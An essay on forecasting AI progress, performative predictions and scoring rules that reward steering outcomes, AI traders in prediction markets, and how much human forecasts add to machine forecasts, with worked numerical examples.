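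The other explanation is that forecasters' usual methods work badly for AI. Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, how often similar things have happened before, which on most questions leads them to predict little change. In the 2022 tournament, two simple rules did well, one predicting no change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast beat only the no-change rule, and the evidence for that was weak. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change more slowly than AI scores.

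Todd describes one way this goes wrong. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score that has just gone from 2% to 4% keeps doubling, it will reach 32% in three more steps, but a forecaster who adds two points at each step will predict 10%. Todd also says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

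The repeated misses favour this second explanation. A single surprise in 2022 should have taught forecasters to expect faster progress, yet they still underestimated it in late 2025 and again the following spring. They had been adjusting, though perhaps not enough. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Institute's panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 twice as much as the experts did, though from a lower starting point. Surveys of AI researchers show a larger shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. It leaves open whether researchers were learning from progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

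The case is not conclusive, because the recent misses on programming, mathematics and revenue may share a cause, such as a few unusually capable models. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI in 2022, but they also expected more progress on climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Experts may simply be more optimistic about their own fields, and on AI the more optimistic forecasts happened to be closer to the truth.

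Neither explanation supports the view that the growth of knowledge can't be forecast at all. In October 2025, Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend on its own benchmark and got late 2026. AI systems had probably reached parity on that benchmark by July 2026, so the projection was only a few months off, though it used no information about how developers would improve their systems. This result doesn't answer Masrani's objection that trends stop, but it suggests that over a year or two, the bigger mistake in AI has been to expect them to stop too soon.

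AI forecasting systems have no comparable record on AI progress, and they may have the same weakness. FutureSearch's forecast about the common cold relied on the record of past failures. That is sensible if medical research continues at its usual pace, but similar reasoning would have failed badly at predicting AI's performance on the Mathematical Olympiad. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

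## Forecasts that change what people do

People act on predictions from a forecaster with a good record, and their actions can change the outcome. In July 2026, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander belongs to a movement that had recently devoted its money and energy to getting such a treaty. He remained hopeful because he thought the question was unlike the ones these systems are good at. If the movement had believed the forecasts and given up, the treaty would have become even less likely, and the forecasts would have looked very accurate.

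A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the forecast outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes that outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that such effects make economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what businesses did and so invalidate itself. His argument gets stronger as forecasters improve, since an inflation forecast from a machine that every bank consults might change a great deal, while an amateur's guess changes nothing.

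### When a published forecast can still be correct

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, answered Morgenstern with a theorem in 1954. If a forecaster publishes the probability p, the true probability of the event becomes R(p), and the forecast is correct if R(p) = p. They proved that if R is continuous, so that a tiny change in p never makes R(p) jump, at least one forecast is correct once published.

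The proof uses the difference R(p) − p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1. If it changes without jumping as p goes from 0 to 1, it must equal 0 for some value of p, and a forecast of that value is correct.

A traffic service might publish the chance that a bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, and drivers who hear a high number go another way. If publishing p makes the chance of a jam R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, the forecast is accurate when p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5. If the service publishes 50%, the bridge will jam on half of such days.

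Finding that number is harder than proving that it exists. A service that always published the latest observed frequency might start at 90%, see jams on 18% of days, publish 18%, and then see jams on 76% of days. Each revision would overshoot by less than the last, and the service would need 17 of them to get within a percentage point of 50%. If drivers reacted more strongly, so that R fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, the swings would grow instead.

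The service must also know how many drivers believe it, because the correct forecast depends on the degree of belief, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If only half the drivers in the example listened, R(p) would be 0.9 − 0.4p and the correct forecast would be 64%. Publishing 50% would then lead to jams on 70% of days. The correct forecast therefore changes as a forecaster gains a reputation, and data from the years when few people followed its advice will mislead it once many do.

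The theorem doesn't apply if the response jumps. Suppose a health agency publishes the chance of a large outbreak, and officials impose restrictions whenever the figure is 30% or more, which cuts the risk from 60% to 5%. Then no published number can be correct, because the true risk is 60% if the agency publishes anything below 30% and 5% otherwise.

Suppose depositors will probably empty a bank if they hear that others are about to. The chance of a run is 5% if the published forecast is below 50%, and 80% otherwise. A forecast of either 5% or 80% would then be correct, and the forecaster determines how likely a run is by choosing which one to publish.

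| Published forecast | True chance of a traffic jam | True chance of an outbreak | True chance of a bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 5% (correct) |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% (correct) | 5% | 80% |
| 80% | 26% | 5% | 80% (correct) |

Sudden jumps in how people respond to a forecast are common enough to matter. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objected to Simon that voters' response to an election forecast may jump at exactly 50%, where the expected winner changes. If some of a candidate's supporters desert her as soon as a poll shows her ahead, there may be no correct poll to publish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a similar problem in a model of a whole economy. A correct forecast might not exist, even when the economy was otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast used a very narrow class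 of data.

Real officials are seldom as rigid as those in the example. Suppose they never act on a forecast below 20%, always act on one above 40%, and become steadily more likely to act in between. Their response is then continuous, and the correct forecast is about 31%. But at 31% they act only about half the time, so the accurate forecast leaves people with a 31% risk of an outbreak, when a forecast above 40% would have cut that risk to 5%.

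Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated even with rigid officials by randomising. The agency could publish a figure just under 30% on about 45% of occasions and exactly 30% on the rest. Outbreaks would then follow 30% of the time overall, so the forecasts would be calibrated for anyone who treats the two figures as the same. Perdomo proves that forecasters can always find such a scheme efficiently, however people respond. He also proves that the resulting forecasts may be useless. In his example, the calibrated forecast is always about 50% and explains none of the variation in outcomes, while a forecaster who announced 0% or 100% would be almost exactly right because people's responses would make the forecast come true.

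### Scores that reward steering

The usual way to keep forecasters honest is to pay them according to their Brier score, which works because their forecasts don't affect the outcome. When forecasts do affect the outcome, the score can reward a forecaster for changing it. In 2020, Perdomo and three colleagues built a general theory of forecasts that affect outcomes, called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that in these cases a forecaster can do well both by learning how people behave and by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A video site does some of both when it predicts what a visitor will watch and then displays that video prominently.

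If the agency in the outbreak example privately expects a 60% risk and publishes that figure, officials will impose restrictions, and the agency's expected Brier score will be 0.35. That is worse than the 0.25 baseline, even though the warning worked. The agency would get its best score, 0.11, by publishing 30%, the lowest figure that still makes officials act. In medicine, preventing the outcome is often the purpose of predicting it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, so a poor score may be a sign of success.

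The bank example is more worrying. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0475 for publishing 5% and 0.16 for publishing 80%, so the forecaster has a reason to keep depositors calm. But if an alarm led to a run 99% of the time, publishing 99% would score 0.0099, and the forecaster would get the best score by causing the run that destroys the bank. Both forecasts are honest, and the Brier score doesn't measure the harm to depositors.

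Forecasters can also gain by publishing numbers they know are wrong. Suppose R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so that the true probability is always halfway between 60% and the forecast. The only correct forecast is then 60%, which has an expected score of 0.24. A forecaster who publishes 100% raises the true probability to 80% and gets a lower, and so better, expected score of 0.20. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never the correct one. They also simulated 948 randomly generated responses to forecasts, each with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10, and in a quarter of the cases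 it was 0.14 or more.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make this error arbitrarily small, but the stakes become absurd. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) avoids the problem with a simple class of rules, but only within a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts that also allows for audits.

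A more practical approach is to train a forecaster to match the outcomes that followed its last forecast, without rewarding it for influencing them. The traffic service's daily revisions work like this. Under suitable conditions, the revisions settle on a correct number, and if there are several, the starting point determines which one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank example, the response changes smoothly with the forecast, and there are three correct numbers, 10%, 60% and 90%. A forecaster that starts at 50% will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% will drift up to 90%. Training doesn't reward the forecaster for steering towards the panic, but its revisions may still lead there.

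Training on questions that have already resolved also avoids the problem, because a forecast can't change a past event. The incentive to steer outcomes would come from rewarding a system for live forecasts that many people act on, and companies that sell such forecasts hope many people will act on them.

### Conditional and private forecasts

The health agency could avoid its dilemma by publishing two numbers, a 60% risk if officials do nothing and a 5% risk if they impose restrictions. Officials would then impose restrictions, and both numbers would still be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a similar Covid example and proves when the method works. The condition must cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. If families stay home because they read "60%", the risk without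 restrictions is no longer 60%, and the agency has to add their behaviour to the condition. A forecast with enough conditions to stay correct may be too complicated to use.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the conditions comes about. Suppose a government must choose between two budgets, and the forecaster knows that the chance of a recession is 50% under the first and 95% under the second. If she says so, the government picks the first and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she falsely gives the first budget a 99% chance of recession, the government picks the second and her expected score improves to 0.0475. The country then probably has a recession, and her false forecast can't be checked because the first budget was never adopted.

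Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this way even when the conditional forecast itself is sound. One of their solutions is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, plus a suitably scaled accuracy score. This requires the decision maker to state in advance what counts as a good result. Another proposal, which Oesterheld and colleagues attribute to Chen and others, is for the decision maker to choose at random now and then, so that every forecast has some chance of a test. Few governments would choose the worse budget just to check a forecaster's honesty. (A conditional forecast may also differ from a causal one, which is a separate difficulty.)

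The more people act on a private forecast, the less keeping it private stops it from changing the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani treated private forecasts as having no influence, but people buy forecasts to act on them. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver because of his terrible record. The agent announces no forecast, but the driver can guess it and may start to drive more carefully. If a firm sells the same private forecast to fifty hedge funds, their trades will soon move the share price to reflect it.

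Forecasters can also predict only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid forecasters who did this so that new restrictions would have little chance to affect the numbers. Such forecasts help hospitals plan next week's beds, but officials deciding whether to impose restrictions need to know about next month.

### Predictors that predict each other

The people in the examples so far only reacted to forecasts, but an opponent in war, business or poker may try to prove the forecaster wrong. Scriven argued that such an opponent can be impossible to predict even in a world without chance and even if the forecaster keeps the forecast secret.

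He assumes that an avoider wants above all to do something other than what a predictor expects. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows about him and can do the same calculations. If that information implies that the avoider will turn left, he can work this out and turns right. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast. Reversing the forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider copies the whole calculation, including the reversal.

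In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's calculations. Suppose each needs an hour more than the other uses. A predictor with eleven hours can predict an avoider who stops after ten, but an avoider with twelve hours can escape that predictor. They can't each have an hour more than the other, so they can't both finish.

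Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be an avoider it fails to predict. They reject Scriven's stronger claim that some avoider could escape every predictor. Letting the avoider calculate for as long as he likes does not establish that claim, because a predictor with the same freedom could keep him calculating forever.

Their reply turns a question about the limits of knowledge into one about computing power. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* reaches a similar result for programs that try to predict a series of ones and zeros (predictors) and programs that try to make the series unpredictable (evaders). For any limit on computing time, some predictor can learn to predict every evader within that limit, and some evader can learn to escape every predictor within it. Hibbard describes this as an arms race in computing resources. A person without a machine would lose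 that race to a well-equipped opponent, whether she was trying to predict the opponent or to avoid being predicted.

An avoider without enough computing power can still choose at random. A predictor then has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly between two options, and a one-in-five chance among five. Scriven applies this to a nuclear attack. A defender who concentrates its missiles around one city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack there. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defender's chance of success falls to 37.5%, and with five cities it falls to 15%. Better forecasting can't raise those figures, because even the attacker's own staff don't know the target until it is drawn.

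Scriven concedes that this unpredictability applies only to agents whose main aim is to avoid prediction, and that even they remain predictable in general terms. The defender can be confident that the attacker will choose one of the five cities, and 80% sure that any given city won't be the target. Most people have no wish to defy forecasters when they buy a car or decide whether to have children. Rival AI systems that bargain or fight on behalf of their owners would have far more reason to avoid being predicted. In a world with many such systems, their individual moves may be among the hardest things to forecast.

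### Markets when research is cheap

Financial markets have both problems, because traders try to outguess one another and the price they produce is a published forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that mathematical models of share prices move those prices when traders act on them, and that the property website Zillow's estimates affect what houses sell for.

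The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a paradox about market prices in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could profit from research. Traders would stop paying for it, and prices would no longer reflect what it could reveal. So prices must stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

Cheaper research should shrink that error. Suppose a trader can buy 100,000 one-dollar contracts before her own purchases move the price. If a forecast costs $10,000, about what a human team may charge, the price must be wrong by 10 cents for her to break even. If it costs $8, as FutureSearch's AI forecast of the common cold did, an error of less than a hundredth of a cent is enough. In a smaller market, where she could buy only 1,000 contracts, the human forecast would cost $10 per contract, more than the dollar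 each could pay out, while the AI forecast would pay for itself if the price were wrong by 0.8 cents.

Even when research gets cheaper, traders still have to pay fees, risk losing their stake and tie up their money. If a platform pays no interest and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she shouldn't pay more than about 68 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in ten years. Better AI forecasts can't correct that price, so markets may remain poor guides to the distant future even if their forecasts for the next month become excellent.

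The paradox may also apply to gathering the information in the first place. An AI system can read every published poll cheaply, but somebody has to pay for the polling. If prices reflect a new poll within seconds, the trader who commissioned it has very little time to profit from it. Systems that copy market prices make this worse, because they use other people's research without contributing any.

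The firms that sell AI forecasts report large profits from trading on pricing errors. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The Straits Times identifies the firm as Preseen and gives the sum as $1.9 million. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to rise and fall with the market. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither article cites audited records. Firms whose systems lost money have less reason to tell journalists. Alexander believes the claims but says the stock-market result could be luck.

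If the Kalshi gain is real, it fits the paradox well. Preseen's founder said he couldn't repeat it because his system had already taken the limited easy money on the site, and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for what was left. Alexander also attributes much of the advantage to diligence. A person may need hours to find one mispriced contract and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, but an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

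Alexander expects this competition to make prediction markets far better. With research costing almost nothing, he writes, hundreds of AI agents could bet on every question and drive the error "down to the theoretical minimum". This holds only if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each agent's forecast has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 agents has a typical error of 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n agents is

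10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, an assumed figure, 100 agents together have a typical error of about 7.8 points, and adding a million more would hardly help. Two independent agents would do better, at about 7.1 points. Agents built on the same few language models have read much the same text, so their errors probably overlap, though nobody seems to have measured by how much in a live market. A market offers some protection, because any trader who doesn't share a mistake can profit from it. But that trader needs enough money to outweigh all the others, and enough confidence to bet that they are wrong.

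Prediction markets could also become less accurate if a handful of firms held most of the money in them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence its own outcome, a market of many small traders still ends up close to a correct forecast, because no single trader gains much by steering the outcome. Large firms would each have more power to move the price and more to gain from influencing the event. Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told AFP that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate markets like Kalshi and Polymarket.

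Alexander thinks prediction markets will matter mainly because they give everyone the same answer. Anyone who just wants an accurate forecast will find it easier to ask an AI system. But one company's system may predict that a candidate would make a good president and another's that he would make a bad one, and either forecast may reflect the bias of the system's makers, its government or its training text. In a market, the systems can bet against one another, and people can trust whichever one wins the most money or simply use the price.

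This is a good argument for markets on questions that divide people, but somebody has to fund them. If 200 agents each spend $8 researching a question, they can recover the $1,600 only from people who bet badly. Sports fans lose plenty of money this way, and Alexander expects bots to compete for it. Very few people will bet badly on whether a particular town should build a second reservoir, so whoever wants that forecast will probably have to subsidise the market.

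A price that everyone treats as the answer is also the forecast most likely to change what people do. Suppose the officials in the outbreak example stopped listening to the health agency and imposed restrictions whenever a contract on the outbreak reached 30 cents. At 30 cents, traders would want to sell because the restrictions would cut the risk to 5%. At 29 cents, they would want to buy because the risk without restrictions would be 60%. They could never settle on a correct price, however cheap their research or capable their machines.

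## When a less accurate human forecast is still worth having

Few forecasts have that much influence on what they predict. For an ordinary decision, a manager who can get a better forecast from a machine may see no reason to ask her staff for theirs. The case for not asking them needs four premises:

1. The machine is more accurate than people on the question at hand.
2. Its forecast arrives in time, at an acceptable price, and from a source the manager can rely on.
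3. A human forecast adds nothing to the machine's.
4. Forecasting has no purpose except to produce a forecast.

If all four are true, the human forecast is pointless. Whether people add anything to the machine's forecast often matters more than whether the machine is more accurate, though public discussion is mostly about accuracy. A person may know something that a much more accurate machine misses. But if she always gives the same answer as the machine, her forecast is no help, even though it is just as accurate.

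### More accurate at what?

Rough parity on benchmarks doesn't show which forecaster is better on a particular question. A forecaster's accuracy can vary a lot even between questions about the same storm. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each hurricane's track and intensity (maximum wind speed). An AI model from Google DeepMind has lately been the best available guide to tracks, but it was less dominant on intensity. For the intensity of eastern Pacific storms in 2025, it was the best single model up to two days ahead, but physics-based hurricane models beat it at longer range, according to the Center's annual review of its own accuracy, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

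The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has an AI model with a much wider gap between track and intensity accuracy. In 2025 it predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's model, but its intensity forecasts were less accurate than a simple average of past storms, as Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports. Anyone who trusted its wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have prepared for far too weak a storm. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the previous year's storms.

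Meteorologists can find such weaknesses because new storms come every year, but nobody has a comparable record for coups or mergers. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* lists geopolitics, policy, emerging technology and the behaviour of institutions as fields where data are sparse and nobody has tested AI against superforecasters on the same questions. Metaculus's comparison of bots with its own professionals partly fills that gap, though Hatch, who works for Good Judgment, replies that those professionals are not superforecasters. The lack of a test is not evidence for either side.

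Machine forecasts are usually much faster and cheaper than human ones, but even a good model may not be ready when a forecast is needed. In 2025, DeepMind's hurricane model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The main American global weather model finishes each run about an hour after the official hurricane forecast is due, so forecasters have to adjust the previous run instead.

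Access to the best systems may also be unequal. DeepMind's forecasts of hurricane tracks are public, but a firm that trades on its own forecasts has good reason to keep the best ones to itself. A company planning a takeover may not want to type its plans into somebody else's system, and a government may not trust a forecast from a foreign supplier. In these cases, the human forecast needs to be compared only with forecasts from systems the decision maker can use.

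Whether someone without the best machine should use a less accurate forecast depends on the decision. A town considering a higher flood wall can benefit from its engineer's forecast even if a hedge fund has a better one. But a trader who buys a contract from someone with a better forecast will tend to overpay, and she would do better to stay out of that market.

### What a forecast is worth

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, adopt a distinction between the quality of forecasts, or how closely they match what happens, and their value, or how much they help the people who use them. For simple decisions, the cost-loss rule connects the two. If someone can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from an event with probability p, she should pay when p is greater than C/L, because the expected loss, p × L, is then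 greater than C.

A less accurate forecast does no harm when it leads to the same decision as a better one. Suppose a person forecasts a 30% chance of losing 100, and a machine correctly forecasts 22%. Someone who can buy protection for 10 should buy it whenever the probability is above 10%, so she should buy it under either forecast. Her neighbour has to pay 25 for the same protection, so he should buy it only above 25%. If he follows the human forecast, he pays 25 to avoid an expected loss of 22 and wastes 3.

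The marginal value of a forecast is how much it improves the outcome of a decision when added to the forecasts already available. For example, whenever heavy rain is due, the owner of a riverside warehouse can move her stock upstairs at a cost of 10 or risk losing 100 in a flood. Floods follow 20% of heavy rains. A well-calibrated machine forecasts a 4% chance of flooding on half of these occasions and 36% on the other half. Her foreman forecasts less accurately, but he knows whether the drain behind the building is blocked. The table shows the chance of a flood in each case and how often the case arises.

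| | Machine forecasts 4% | Machine forecasts 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Drain clear | 1% (3 occasions in 8) | 24% (1 in 8) |
| Drain blocked | 13% (1 in 8) | 40% (3 in 8) |

With no forecast, the owner should always move the stock, at a cost of 10. If she follows the machine, her average cost falls to 7, because half the time she pays 10 and half the time she accepts an expected loss of 4. If she has only the foreman's report on the drain, her average cost is about 8.4. If she has both, it is about 6.6.

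So the foreman would save her about 1.6 per occasion if she had no machine, but only about 0.4 when she has one. All of the 0.4 comes from the one occasion in eight when the machine forecasts 4% and the drain is blocked. When the machine forecasts 36%, she moves the stock whatever he tells her. If his time costs more than 0.4 per occasion, she shouldn't ask him.

### Knowledge the machine lacks

The foreman could also tell the machine about the drain, and then nobody would need his forecast, though his information would still be valuable. This is a strong objection to defending human forecasting on the basis of private knowledge, since many things that only one person knows could be stated in a sentence.

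Some people would not share what they know with an AI. Party leaders who have privately agreed to pass a bill may be unwilling to describe the deal to an outside company's system. One of them could still tell a colleague that the bill has a 95% chance of passing, which conveys much of what she knows without revealing the terms. An experienced engineer may also sense that a project is in trouble before she can explain why, and her forecast may be the only way others can use that knowledge.

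It is unclear how much such tacit knowledge is worth. Telling the Future accepts that language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living, but says this matters less than its writer once believed. In his view, people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take them too long, whereas a machine can do the analysis. His work with Preseen gives him a stake in this conclusion, but the good results of AI systems on short-range questions support it.

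People also know their own intentions. A machine may estimate from the history of similar firms that a family business has a 30% chance of being sold within two years. But the owner will decide whether to sell, and she may already have made up her mind.

### Averaging the two forecasts

Often neither forecaster can point to a fact that the other lacks, and it is natural to average their forecasts. The average can be more accurate than the better of the two forecasts if they make different mistakes. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* traces the standard treatment to a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, which combined two predictions of how many miles airline passengers would fly. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give the derivation.

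Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Let the machine's typical error be m, the human's typical error h, and the correlation between their errors ρ. If the human forecast gets a weight of w and the machine's gets the rest, the average squared error of the combination is

w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)ρmh

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

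w = (m² − ρmh) / (m² + h² − 2ρmh)

A less accurate human forecast deserves some weight (w > 0) only if the correlation between the human's and the AI's errors, ρ, is lower than the ratio of the AI's error to the human's, m/h.

If the machine's typical error is 1 and the human's is 1.25, that ratio is 0.8. The table shows what happens at different correlations.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the human | Change in squared error at the best weight | Change in squared error with equal weights |
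|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | −39% | −36% |
| 0.5 | 29% | −11% | −5% |
| 0.7 | 15% | −2% | +8% |
| 0.9 | none | none | +20% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the human forecast a weight of minus 40%, which would mean moving the machine's forecast away from the human's. That works only if the correlation is known very precisely, so in practice the human forecast should get no weight. At a correlation of 0.7, the human forecast can improve the machine's if it is weighted correctly, but the last column shows that a plain average of the two is worse than the machine alone.

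If human and AI forecasts are equally accurate, as they roughly are on current benchmarks, each should get half the weight unless their errors are identical. The gain may be small. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the forecasts reduces squared error by only 5%. If AI improves until human errors are twice as large as its own, adding the human forecast will help only if the correlation is below 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the human forecast should get about 11% of the weight and would reduce squared error by 4%.

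Surprises that nobody could foresee make these percentage gains even smaller. They add the same amount to both forecasters' squared errors, which leaves the best weight unchanged but makes any improvement a smaller share of the total. If three-quarters of the machine's squared error came from such surprises, the 11% gain in the table would shrink to less than 3%.

Nobody knows the right weight in advance either. Suppose a person and a machine have answered the same fifty questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so with the errors used in the table, the best weight for the human could be anywhere from 34% down to 15%. Economists have long found that theoretically optimal weights often do worse on new data than a plain average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction for this "forecast combination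 puzzle".

A second AI model may also provide the variety expected from people. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined language models' forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Many leading models gave highly correlated forecasts, so adding more of them helped little. Grok 4 improved the combined forecast more than its accuracy alone would suggest, because its forecasts were less like the others'. A person with unusual views could help for the same reason, but she would have to add more than another model that costs a few cents to run.

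### When people join the machine

A tournament run by researchers at the University of Michigan and two other business schools found no benefit from adding people. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to compare 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predict which would raise the most money. All 30 were still raising funds, so nobody could look up the answers. They scored each predicted ranking by how closely it matched the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

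| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best of three investors with business-school training | 0.45 |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 |
| Gemini and the best investor combined | 0.67 |

The combination formula helps explain the last row. If Gemini's ranking and the investor's had a correlation of about 0.58, the top of the range Csaszar and colleagues report between the investors and the leading models, an equal blend would score roughly 0.67. At that correlation, the best blend would give the investor's ranking only about 4% of the weight, far less than the half it received.

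The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is small for a test with 30 projects. Even the much larger gap between Gemini and the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified the best of about twenty models after the results were in, whereas an investor would have to choose one beforehand. And they removed most of what people might have added, by giving everyone the same 500-word summaries, written by GPT-5, which left out the product's name, the backers' comments and the money raised so far. This was a fair test of judgement, but it can't measure the value of private knowledge. Csaszar and colleagues expect firms with equally good AI to compete on their private data and on how they frame the problem.

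The managers' result also shows that a forecast can be poor overall and still be valuable. They ranked the projects poorly, but their top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. A backer with money for five projects would have done better by following the managers. Luck may explain this too, because one project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top-five total, and missing it would be enough to create such a gap.

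Experiments outside forecasting have produced a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result from a person with AI would beat about 70% of results from people alone, but only about 36% of results from the better of the two working alone.

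The same researchers found nearly the same thing in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that earlier analysis, the effect of people and AI working together depended on which was better to begin with. Working together improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but lowered the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better.

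The newer analysis has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Comparing teams with "the better of the two" is also slightly unfair to them, because the better partner's score may be partly luck. Still, two largely separate sets of studies agree, and they contradict the common assumption that a person checking a machine's work can only help. Studies showing that AI assistants improve people's results leave open whether the person improves on what the AI would do alone.

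People who work with a machine can lose accuracy both by overruling it when it is right and by following it when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20 and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. A forecaster who starts from the machine's number will likewise tend to share its mistakes, which makes their errors more correlated and her forecast less valuable. She would do better to write down her own forecast first and have somebody combine the two afterwards with a fixed weight. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they treat this as a lead for further experiments.

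Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from "Superforecasters plus AI", but it offers no results from such teams. Hatch told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" where data are sparse and conditions are changing. People look backwards too, and superforecasters' reliance on base rates may help explain why they underestimated AI progress. Hatch proposes a contest between AI systems and his firm's forecasters, but it would test the firm's main claim only if it also included mixed teams.

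### Forecasters and weather models

Weather services have combined people and machines for decades. At the US Weather Prediction Center, forecasters compare several computer models, check them against current observations and draw their own map of expected rain. Novak and colleagues measured how well these maps predicted where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They took all the places where that much rain was forecast or fell, and calculated the share where it was both forecast and fell. On this score the forecasters beat the two main American models by 20 to 40% over roughly two decades, and they beat the stronger European model by 5 to 15% between 2008 and 2012.

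But in 2012 human forecasters did no better than an automatic blend of many models that corrected for each model's known faults. The blend was ready an hour before the human forecast. People had no clear advantage over it even for rainfall of three inches or more, although experts had suggested that human skill would matter most in extreme events. At the rate models were then improving, the American global model would have needed about 13 years to match the human forecasters, while the blend had already matched them. Much of what people added seems to have come from comparing models and allowing for their faults, which software can also do.

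AI has recently begun to outperform official forecasts of hurricane tracks too. The Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025, so its official forecasts already combine human and AI work. That year its Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than the established blends of models, but DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was better from two to five days ahead. Its lead grew in 2026, and up to 6 September its five-day track forecasts across the Atlantic and the Pacific were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, Local 10 reports.

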